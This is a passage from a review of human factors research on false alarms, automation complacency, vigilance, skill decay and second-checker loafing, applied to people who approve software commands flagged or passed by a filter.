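The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described early experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later warned them of another shock. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. Researchers now call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. But Breznitz's experiments measured fear, and a person who is less afraid of an alarm may still respond to it.

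In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students working on a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as was genuine, a pattern known as probability matching. The others answered nearly all or nearly none.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are genuine, is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell one alarm from another. The best policy is then to answer every alarm or none, because the trade-off between ignoring a genuine alarm and answering a false one is the same each time. If ignoring a genuine alarm is 100 times as bad as answering a false one, it is better to answer all of them as soon as more than about 1% are genuine. Someone who matches when 10% are genuine will ignore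 nine out of ten genuine alarms.

But if alarms differ in ways people can see, answering only a tenth of them can work very well, provided those are the ones that need a response. Fernandes and colleagues cite a claim that nurses also match their response rate to how reliable they think the alarms are, answering about 10% when they think 10% are reliable. The timing studies suggest that nurses take the type of alarm into account, since they reached lethal-rhythm alarms almost nine times as fast as other alarms. How much harm matching does therefore depends on whether people can tell from a prompt if it needs their attention.

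False alarms can also make people trust a system less when it raises no alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while watching for system failures with an imperfect automatic aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made participants slower to act on alarms and less willing to trust the aid when it gave none, while misses seemed to affect only that trust. The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, described earlier, had the opposite result, so whether a filter should err toward misses or false alarms depends on the task and the consequences of each error.

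### The 70% threshold

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) gave a much-quoted estimate of how reliable an alarm has to be before it is worth having. They used results from 20 studies to compare how well people did with an imperfect aid and with none. When they plotted the benefit against the aid's reliability, the fitted line crossed zero at about 70%, so below that people would on average have done better without the aid. Reliability mattered more when people had a lot else to do, presumably because they then depended on the aid.

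The 70% threshold refers to reliability, which in this analysis is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including those where it raises no alarm. It is not the share of alarms that must be genuine. The filter in the first section's table was right about 947 of 1,000 commands, so its reliability was 94.7%, far above the threshold, yet only 12% of its alarms were genuine. A filter that flagged none of those commands would have a reliability of 99%.

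The measure works fairly well in laboratory tasks, where experimenters make failures common enough to study. When dangers are rare, almost any filter passes the 70% mark, including those that would overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms. That mark is where an average line across tasks with different costs and workloads crosses zero, and nothing abrupt happens there. It gives some reason to distrust an aid that is wrong a third of the time in a task with frequent failures, but it can't be used to set a limit on needless prompts.

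### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore alarms

The clearest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers who guide aircraft between airports have software that warns them when two planes seem likely to come too close. Investigators had partly blamed some collisions on controllers who no longer heeded such warnings, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in records of real traffic (*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*).

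Researchers analysed 495 air traffic control alerts, together with the aircraft's paths and the controllers' actions. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. If false alarms dull attention, controllers at the centres with the highest share of false alerts should have missed more genuine alerts or reacted later. Those controllers left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were genuine, and no delay in responding. In many cases, controllers had changed a plane's course before the alert came.

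This suggests one reason for the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so an alert usually concerns something they have already noticed and can judge at a glance. Bliss and colleagues' students had little besides the alarm to go by. The study offers some support for this explanation, because when two flight paths were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the system to warn them and complied less with its warnings.

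The kind of false alert may also matter. The software projects where two planes are heading, so a false alert will often involve planes that really are converging. Such an alert gives less reason for contempt than a heart alarm set off by a patient brushing his teeth, one of the causes of false alarms that Drew and colleagues describe. Controllers also have long training and personal responsibility for a collision, unlike students in an experiment.

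Another possible explanation is that more of the controllers' alerts were genuine. Even at the worst centre, about four in ten were, compared with roughly one in eight in the children's intensive care unit and one in a hundred on the ward. The study doesn't show what controllers would do at those lower rates. It also compared existing centres, which differ in their traffic and staff, and it could have missed a small effect.

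### What a designer can estimate

No study identifies how many prompts per hour it takes for attention to fail. In the 2015 hospital study, responses were slower when there were more than 30 needless alarms in two hours, or one every four minutes, and slower still when there were more than 80, but the larger follow-up found no such effect. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptances fell with each additional reminder, without a threshold. Counting prompts is still useful because each one takes time and repeats are easy to remove.

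The share of prompts that are genuine is a better guide, and a designer can estimate it before anyone sees a prompt. In a clearing design with base rate p, filter catch rate f and filter false alarm rate a, this share, q, is

q = pf / (pf + (1 − p)a)

The table uses the earlier example, in which 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the filter flags 90 of those 100. The last column assumes a reviewer who ignores the content of the prompts and rejects a share of them equal to the share that is genuine.

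| Filter's false alarm rate | Prompts | Genuine prompts | Dangers stopped by blind matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 81 |
| 1% | 189 | 48% | 43 |
| 5% | 585 | 15% | 14 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 8% | 8 |

A reviewer who rejected every prompt would stop all 90 flagged dangers. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the system might stop anywhere from 14 to 90 dangerous actions, or fewer than 14 if the reviewer approves everything. The number depends mostly on whether the reviewer can tell prompts about real dangers from false alarms, so the estimate is very uncertain until somebody tests this.

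In the field studies, when about half the alerts were genuine, trained people with their own view of the situation showed no sign of ignoring the real ones. When between 1% and 13% were genuine, nurses took minutes to answer most alarms but still reacted quickly to those that were recognisably serious. A designer should expect trouble in that lower range if prompts look alike, if the same question keeps coming back, or if the reviewer knows nothing about the action beyond what the prompt says. There is little field evidence for rates between 13% and about half.

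The upper range is hard to reach when dangerous actions are rare. For half the prompts to be genuine, the filter's false alarm rate can't be much higher than p × f, which is 0.9% in this example and would be 0.09% if only one action in a thousand were dangerous.

Prompts about dangerous actions are even rarer in a blocking design. In the earlier calculation, they made up only about one prompt in a thousand, a tenth of the share of alarms that were actionable on the children's ward. Applying the hospital results to such a system means extrapolating well beyond what these studies observed.

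## Estimating what a reliable filter does to checking

A reviewer behind a blocking filter receives no alarms that could cause fatigue, so the main worry is complacency. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have studied complacency by letting automation fail and counting how many failures people notice.

### A flight simulation with imperfect automation

Most later work builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, in 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, switched pumps to hold fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored a set of engine gauges. Automation normally corrected any gauge reading that went out of range. When it failed to, the participant had to notice and step in.

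Reliability in this experiment is the share of malfunctions that the automation caught, which is equivalent to the filter's catch rate. For some participants it stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% (14 or 9 malfunctions in every 16). For others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes, so its average was the same as the average of the two constant levels.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had steady reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation switched between levels of reliability detected about 82%. These percentages correspond to h in the earlier formulas, the person's catch rate on what the filter lets through. When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was steady or switching.

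The gap is large enough to change which system is safer. If the 33% applies to participants with the better of the two steady versions, they and the automation together caught about 92% of malfunctions (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.33). Switching automation caught only about 72% by itself, but about 95% when combined with an alert person. These figures don't justify making a filter worse on purpose, because a filter that catches 99% would beat both totals even if the person checking it noticed only a third of what it missed.

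Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than most filters anyone would deploy, and participants who see failures that often have reason to expect more. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed only once in a session, either early or late. Participants who had the other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than those who only watched the gauges, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

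A developer who gets prompts while working on something else resembles the participants with three tasks. Someone employed only to review commands is more like those who had just the gauges, which is a point in favour of dedicated reviewers. But the comparison is loose, because a gauge can go wrong while nobody is looking at it, whereas a prompt holds the action until somebody answers. The prompt ensures that the person looks at the screen, but she may still not work out what the command will do.

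### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained the results by how people divide their attention. On this account, people who miss automation failures are usually attending to something else. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Neglecting a manual task makes it go worse at once, while the automated task usually runs well without attention.

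Workload determines how much a person gains by looking away, but how safe that seems depends on trust, which grows with experience of the automation. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad follows, the decision looks right, so the next check is easier to skip. Noticing a failure interrupts this process, at least for a time. The switching automation may have kept people alert because every ten minutes or so they saw fresh evidence that it could fail.

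Little interrupts this process behind a blocking filter, because a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts no longer notices what the filter missed. If the damage shows up weeks later, or in another team's files, she may never connect it with a prompt she approved.

The review closely links complacency to automation bias, in which people give an automated aid's verdict more weight than it deserves. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem that the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Approving a dangerous command because the filter let it through is an error of omission. According to the review, attention plays a part in both complacency and automation bias, and a person can look straight at the relevant reading without taking it in. A log showing that a reviewer opened the details of a command is therefore weak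 evidence that she checked it.

The review is pessimistic about remedies. Experts and beginners both become complacent, and simple practice does not cure it. Both are also prone to automation bias, which neither training nor instructions prevent. Teams are prone to it too, so adding a second reviewer is not an obvious solution. Simple practice with a reliable system mostly adds to the system's good record, but training in which the automation visibly fails has had some success in reducing complacency.

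### Why attention fades during a long session

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do except watch a clock, so competing tasks can't explain their vigilance decrement. Researchers have two main explanations for it.

One explanation is that watching is hard work. It uses up mental resources faster than they recover, so performance falls until the person rests. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued for this in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, partly on the grounds that people find these apparently idle tasks demanding. The other explanation is that watching is so dull that attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. Aerossurance quotes researchers at two French institutes who suspect that mind wandering is closely tied to how people lose track of automated tasks, but who add that nobody has yet demonstrated the causal link.

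Mackworth's own results fit neither explanation perfectly. The half-hour break helped, as one would expect if resources had run down, but a break also relieves boredom. The telephone message urging more effort helped without giving anybody a rest. Drifting attention explains that more easily, unless people had kept some effort in reserve and used it because of the message.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed a different reason why too little work can harm performance. They theorised that attentional capacity shrinks to match a reduced workload, which would leave a person with almost nothing to do poorly prepared for a sudden difficult judgement. The 1993 experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this theory, because the participants with the least to do were the best at noticing failures. However, their sessions were short and the failures were frequent.

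The explanations make different predictions about short, frequent prompts. If resources run down, performance depends on how many judgements a person has made since the last rest and how hard they were. Someone should then get worse when answering 300 prompts in a row, but not when answering the same 300 over a week. A developer may get less rest between prompts than their spacing suggests, because her own work is demanding.

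If attention drifts, the sameness of the prompts matters more than their number. Each prompt briefly brings the reviewer's attention back, so frequent prompts ought to be better than a silent display. But after giving dozens of identical prompts the same answer, the reviewer can click without thinking while their attention stays elsewhere. Varied prompts should then help even if the reviewer gets no extra rest. If capacity shrinks, the risk is greatest after a quiet spell, when a filter that has removed nearly all the routine prompts passes a complicated one.

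No experiment described here tested these predictions on confirmation prompts, so they are still guesses, but they suggest what a designer could look for. A catch rate that falls over a long queue and recovers after lunch suggests depletion, although a lunch break also relieves boredom. A catch rate that recovers as soon as the prompts change suggests drift.

All of these accounts imply that a reviewer cannot stay fully attentive indefinitely. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary with no data of its own, goes further and calls perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. A safety case that needs the reviewer to catch everything the filter misses assumes a level of performance that no experiment has produced.

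### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki rejected the assumption behind all of this, that a missed failure is a sign that someone checked too little. A person with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the person's other tasks justify checking that gauge only once every 25 seconds. Someone who follows that schedule perfectly will miss 60% of the faults. Calling someone complacent requires knowing the best rate of checking and showing that they checked less often.

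By this standard, a reviewer who reads none of the prompts behind a working filter can look negligent without being complacent, because in the earlier calculation reading each one took more time than it was worth. Moray and Inagaki thought the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", and here the fault would lie with whoever decided to show such prompts.

The 1993 and 1996 experiments do not meet this standard. They counted detections, which depend on where people looked but also on luck and on whether they understood what they saw, and they did not compare anyone's checking with a best rate. The large difference between steady and switching automation still shows that experience of the automation changed how well people monitored it, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the right amount of checking.

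*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which presents the flight-simulation model described earlier, does give a best rate of checking. Its result suggests that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring, because people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as the automation's good record gets longer.

Better evidence of complacency comes from *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could verify each diagnosis by calling up particular readings. The researchers knew which readings a full verification required, so they could compare that set with what each student opened. The students generally checked less than the full set, though those who had met wrong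 diagnoses in training checked more than the others.

This meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard that does not depend on whether the person missed anything, but it may not be the right standard. A complete check is the best policy only if wrong diagnoses are harmful or common enough to justify the time, and a student who skipped one reading in five may have been taking a reasonable risk. Strictly speaking, the experiment measured incomplete verification, which is probably what the designer wants to know about when a miss would be disastrous.

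Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected more radically that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific concept. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things people can measure, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

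The first two charges are easiest to see in an accident report that says an operator missed a signal because he was complacent, when the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed it. An engineer can't learn from this explanation what to change, and no miss could count against it. The third charge has some support from British railways. According to Aerossurance, investigators who reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more often than any other factor, but Aerossurance warns that this may have been a convenient label. In one near miss, a team had walked back along an open line without trouble before lunch and assumed they could do the same afterwards. No automation was involved, and the earlier safe walk explains their decision better than complacency does.

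Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broadened the criticism to the habit of viewing people as parts of a work system, which they trace to Newton's mechanics and the eighteenth-century materialist La Mettrie. A formula that gives a reviewer the same catch rate regardless of the prompt, the deadline or her other work is an example of this habit.

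Dekker, Hollnagel and the psychologist David Woods had criticized several concepts of this kind. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be falsified. They cited a large body of experiments and said that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can model them on a computer. If researchers can measure someone's trust in a filter before it fails, then saying "she trusted it too much" does more than restate that she missed something.

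That is a good answer to the charge of circularity for situation awareness, mental workload and trust, but it does not cover complacency. Complacency needs its own measure, independent of the miss, and the record of which readings the students opened is one of the few examples.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) answers the charge of mere relabelling in another way. Its model, a computer simulation made of simple linked units that change with experience, reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of task complexity and of varying the automation's reliability, and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the operator. A mechanism can therefore produce the pattern even if the operator isn't smug. However, reproducing known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones. Wang and Pinto call the status of hidden states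 such as trust and vigilance controversial but, taking an engineer's view, find them useful for building models.

The critics seem right about how accident reports use the word "complacency", and the experimenters seem right that people monitor automation differently once it has a record of reliability. A designer can accept both points and avoid the word. According to Aerossurance's description of her 2012 paper, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggested asking instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. A reviewer who thinks the filter catches 90% of dangerous commands when it catches half has misperceived the risk, and telling her the true figure should help. It won't change the behaviour of a reviewer who already knows the figure and clicks anyway because the losses fall on someone else.

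### How people lose the ability to check

Over months and years, a reviewer may lose the ability to check, even if still willing. Bainbridge warned that automation takes away the practice operators need to maintain their skill. Gan and Gan (2026) turned this warning into an economic model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They define verification capacity as the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker.

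In the model, the person and the checker supply independent evidence, so the squares of their sensitivities (d′) add up:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The argument depends on each extra unit of evidence helping less once detection is nearly perfect. The model sets the baseline, which is what someone without special training could detect, at 0.25 units. If false alarms are held at 5% and the automated checker is weak, worth 2.25 units, one unit of human skill raises detection from about 47% to 59%. With a strong checker, worth 16 units, the same unit of skill raises detection from 99.1% to 99.4%. An organization that pays for practice and training will therefore sensibly buy less of both when it has the strong checker.

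Gan and Gan simulated organizations that bear the full consequences of undetected errors and choose how much skill to maintain. In the simulation, the checker works for a long time and then suddenly becomes unavailable. The percentages come from the simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organization.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detected while checker works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
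|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker has kept a detection rate only slightly above the 12.6% that untrained people would achieve in the model. This is still a reasonable choice because, averaged over good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. Its losses are concentrated in the interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organization misses 23.0%. Requiring it to be able to detect half of all errors whenever the checker failed would raise its costs by about 15%. The other two organizations could meet that requirement at no extra cost.

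An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. Retraining people afterwards does not protect the decisions made in the meantime. If skill fades by 10% per period and retraining takes four periods to take effect, the organization must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

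Rejecting more prompts is an easy way to improve detection during an outage. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection with the most informative checker from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no added skill.

The model assumes that human skill adds something while the checker works, and that skill and the checker mostly substitute for each other. The result may not hold for tools that make an expert's interpretation more valuable. The simulated rates of forgetting and retraining are illustrative, so the table shows the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict how fast the skill of a particular system's reviewers will decline.

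Evidence from real work shows weaker unaided performance but does not establish the model's explanation for it. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but their effort or their mix of patients may also have changed. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Experiments with people learning a programming library suggest that AI assistance can also affect whether they develop the skill in the first place, depending on how they use it.

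Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and needs 40 hours under supervision to regain one. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days. No comparable minimum exists for people who approve software commands, and many of them are ordinary users who never learned how to check those commands.

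A blocking filter probably makes the problem worse than the model estimates, because it removes most dangerous items before anyone sees them and so gives the reviewer little practice in recognising them. In the model, the checker gives its evidence to the reviewer, who still encounters the errors. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has stopped working and begin to rebuild their skill at once. If a filter fails silently, they do not start rebuilding it, and detection can stay at the level in the fourth column or fall further.

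## When the person checks second

In the flight-simulation experiments, people watched an automated task while doing other things. Confirming a prompt is a narrower task, in which a person judges an item that software has already judged. Researchers have studied this by having some people inspect images alone and others inspect the same images after a robot or a colleague had done so.

### Inspecting circuit boards behind a robot

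Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images started out blurred, and participants sharpened them by moving a small square across them with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each image a person uncovered and how long it took.

About half the participants worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking the work of an industrial robot arm, which they had watched moving a camera over trays of boards. They saw red squares around the defects it had supposedly found, but the researchers had scripted these marks. The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. The squares marked every defect in three blocks but missed five in the fourth. Nobody received feedback during the roughly 90-minute session.

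People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered around 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

The researchers infer that people who checked after the robot still searched but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite an experiment in which people opened the readings that would have revealed an automated aid's error, but missed the error and did not know what the readings had been. In another study, most of the pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. If reviewers' attention lapses in the same way with confirmation prompts, neither the time they spend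 nor their own account of their effort will reveal it.

This inference is indirect, because nobody measured attention. The statistical tests of search time and area also left out the fourth block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. Average search times in that block were similar, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so a modest loss of effort could have gone unnoticed.

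The difference in detection is fragile too. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but a replication with another 42 people could easily fail to find the effect.

The average may also hide large differences between people. If everyone checking after the robot had been 66% likely to spot each defect, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.1. The actual figure was 1.6, compared with 0.9 for people working alone. Some people checking after the robot probably searched as well as they would have alone, while others missed most of the five defects.

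Even if the loss is real, the robot is still worth having. By the break-even condition given earlier, the drop in the person's catch rate from about 85% to 66% would cancel out the robot's contribution only if the robot caught less than about 55% of defects, and it caught 94.8%. Out of 1,000 defects, the robot would miss 52. A person who checked as well as those working alone would miss about 8 of these, while a person who checked like those behind the robot would miss about 18. The second check still catches most of the defects the robot misses, but more than twice as many escape as tests of people working alone would suggest.

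### Social loafing

The researchers designed this experiment to look for social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, trace the idea to a 1913 experiment by Maximilien Ringelmann, who had men pull on a rope in groups. As the groups got larger, their pull fell further short of the sum of the individual pulls.

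According to Cymek and colleagues, people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution, when their partner does the task well, when the partner's work duplicates theirs, and when the task seems to have little value. Most of these conditions apply to a reviewer who repeats the work of a good filter. A log can show who approved each item, but usually nobody learns which approvals were wrong unless damage follows.

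Experimental evidence suggests that the first person's performance affects how carefully the second person checks. Cymek describes a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. These second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when the first person was less reliable. A partner who does badly can make people try harder, which psychologists call social compensation.

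A partner's reputation seems to matter less than the errors people see the partner make. In a simulated ultrasonic test of a copper component, some inspectors learned that a highly experienced colleague had inspected it first, while others heard only that another person had. Both groups found about the same number of flaws, probably because they could see that the colleague had caught only 66% of them. Exaggerated claims about a filter may therefore do little harm when reviewers can see its errors, but reviewers behind a blocking filter rarely can.

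Other experiments have tested whether people monitor differently when someone can identify their individual work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even a team's combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss in performance. In both cases, people shared the monitoring with other people, not with a filter.

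Whether people loaf behind software depends partly on why they loaf at all. Stieglitz and colleagues describe three explanations. People may feel less responsible when others share the responsibility, they may see that the job will get done without their full effort, or they may match the effort of those around them. The idea that the job will get done anyway applies most easily to a filter, because it requires only that the filter leave the person little to add, as in the earlier calculation, where reading each prompt took more time than it saved. Shared responsibility would apply only if people felt that software could take some of the blame. Matching effort has no obvious equivalent, because a filter does not reduce its effort as a coworker might.

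Loafing and complacency can look the same, but a reviewer is loafing if they check less than they would alone, and complacent if they check less than the filter's failure rate warrants. Someone who skims prompts behind an excellent filter may therefore be loafing without being complacent, since the filter rarely fails. If they would have skimmed the prompts even when working alone, they aren't loafing, but they may still be complacent if the filter fails often enough to warrant closer checking.

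There is little direct evidence that people loaf when they work with machines. Before the circuit-board experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Participants with a partner filled as many bags as they did alone and made no more mistakes, although those working with the robot tended to say that they had tried less. Stieglitz and colleagues had 102 people judge car reviews with a chatbot's help, and reported signs of loafing. But their evidence consists of self-ratings and correlations. Their loafing scale also included the statement that the assistant "facilitated the processing of the task", so a participant who simply found the chatbot useful would have scored higher on loafing.

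### Open and blinded checks

In 2024, Cymek used simulated mammograms to test open checks, where the second checker sees the first verdict, and blinded checks, where they do not. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F, and only one image in ten contained an E. A frame around the images changed colour if a participant took too long.

The blinded experiment had 60 participants, who worked alone or believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Cymek expected people in both positions to loaf because they had a partner doing the same search, but found no loafing in either. People working alone found 40% of the targets. First inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, but chance could explain these differences. Pairs found 71% between them, compared with the roughly 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%.

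In the open experiment, which had 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted these too. For three blocks, the marks covered every target. The last block had nine targets but no marks.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found in last block (of 9) | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
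| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair, combined afterwards | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many targets they found. The clearest difference was that second inspectors made fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They apparently demanded more evidence before adding a mark, which is sensible when the first inspector has already found every target.

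Pairs found nearly twice as many targets as people working alone, but Cymek formed these pairs after the experiment by combining the results of first and second inspectors. First inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector with a real partner would have seen that partner's marks, and Cymek suggests that such a mediocre partner might make people try harder. The sudden absence of marks may also have alerted some second inspectors. As a group, second inspectors uncovered as much of each image in the last block as before, or slightly more, while the other groups uncovered less as time went on.

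Pairs in the open experiment did about as well overall as pairs in the blinded one. This may be partly because first inspectors worked harder when they knew somebody would see their marks. They searched longer than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Their extra effort may have offset the shorter searches of second inspectors. A filter will not work harder because a person sees its verdicts, so an open check behind one may shorten the person's search with nothing to offset it.

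Cymek and Manzey had found a much larger loss in 2022, in experiments with a simulated chemical plant. Participants did three tasks at once, including quality control, which they did either alone or in sequence with a partner. Nobody loafed in the blinded version, but in the open version, people who came second to a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and missed more faults. The loss grew as they learned how good the partner was. They did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that they alone were responsible for. Even so, pairs together checked more and found more faults than people working alone.

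The extra tasks are a likely reason for the difference, since people in the flight simulation also monitored worse when they had other work to do. But as Cymek notes, the chemical experiments and the simulated mammograms differed in other ways. For example, the partner's alerts in the chemical plant showed only that a product was faulty, while the marks on the mammograms showed where to look.

Multitasking cannot explain the robot experiment, where people had only one task and still missed more. People checking after the robot found 66% of the unmarked defects, while people working alone found 85%. In Cymek's open experiment, second inspectors of mammograms found 34% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%. The two results are compatible only because both experiments were small. The mammogram task was so difficult that people working alone missed most of the targets, which left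 less room for a loss of attention to lower the detection rate.

Evidence from real mammography is also mixed. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each image, and Cymek cites studies that found a small gain in cancer detection, no gain, or a gain that false alarms outweighed. A study in the south of the Netherlands found that blinded double reading detected slightly more cancers than open double reading but also produced slightly more false alarms. These studies did not measure effort, so they cannot show whether radiologists loafed. They also concern two human readers, and a radiologist may treat a colleague's verdict differently from a program's.

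Reviewing prompts behind a blocking filter is close to an open check, since the reviewer can infer the filter's verdict. But inspectors in the open experiments also saw the targets their partner had found. Seeing these targets showed them that the partner was good, which might encourage loafing, but also reminded them what a target looked like. Reviewers behind a blocking filter don't get this reminder, and they may still assume without evidence that the filter is good.

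### Why people miss rare targets

The robot experiment's result has another possible explanation. People working alone had 24 unmarked defects to find in every 80 images. People checking after the robot had none in the first 240 images and five in the last 80. People miss rare targets more often even when they work alone, so those checking after the robot may have missed defects because so few were left to find.

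Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew attention to this low-prevalence effect. Their participants looked for tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners too.

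People ought to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a fourfold increase in the miss rate need not be negligence. Suppose an ideal observer treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and misses 7% of targets when half the displays contain one. By the criterion formula given earlier, this observer would miss about 53% when 1% of displays contain one. The comparison is rough because the formula ignores how a person searches a display, but it suggests that participants reacted to rarity less than they would have if they were only trying to be right as often as possible. Their performance is disturbing mainly because missing a weapon or a tumour is far worse than a false alarm.

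The total number of misses still falls as targets become rarer. In 1,000 displays, a 7% miss rate at 50% prevalence means 35 missed tools, while a 30% miss rate at 1% prevalence means three. So a filter that removes most dangers will nearly always reduce the number that get past the person, even if the person misses a larger share of the rest.

Later work attributed the effect mainly to a shifted criterion. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity. When targets were rare, people also took less time to decide that nothing was there. The researchers concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people need before they call an item a target and how long they search before giving up.

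For a person reading a command, this could mean that they read the whole command and give a suspicious part the benefit of the doubt, or that they stop before reaching that part. Instructions about what to reject would help only in the first case.

Becker and colleagues treat the shifted criterion as the classic view but note that some researchers have since reported changes in sensitivity too. They also describe evidence that people's eyes are less drawn to things that resemble a rare target. Their own experiments could not settle the dispute, because false alarms were close to zero.

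Attempts to remove the effect give some evidence about its causes. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate it, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at neither made them search more thoroughly nor reduced the effect. The effect did disappear when people only had to pick the item that most resembled a target, and they often picked the real one. But it returned when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. This suggests that the effect arises in the decision and not only in the search.

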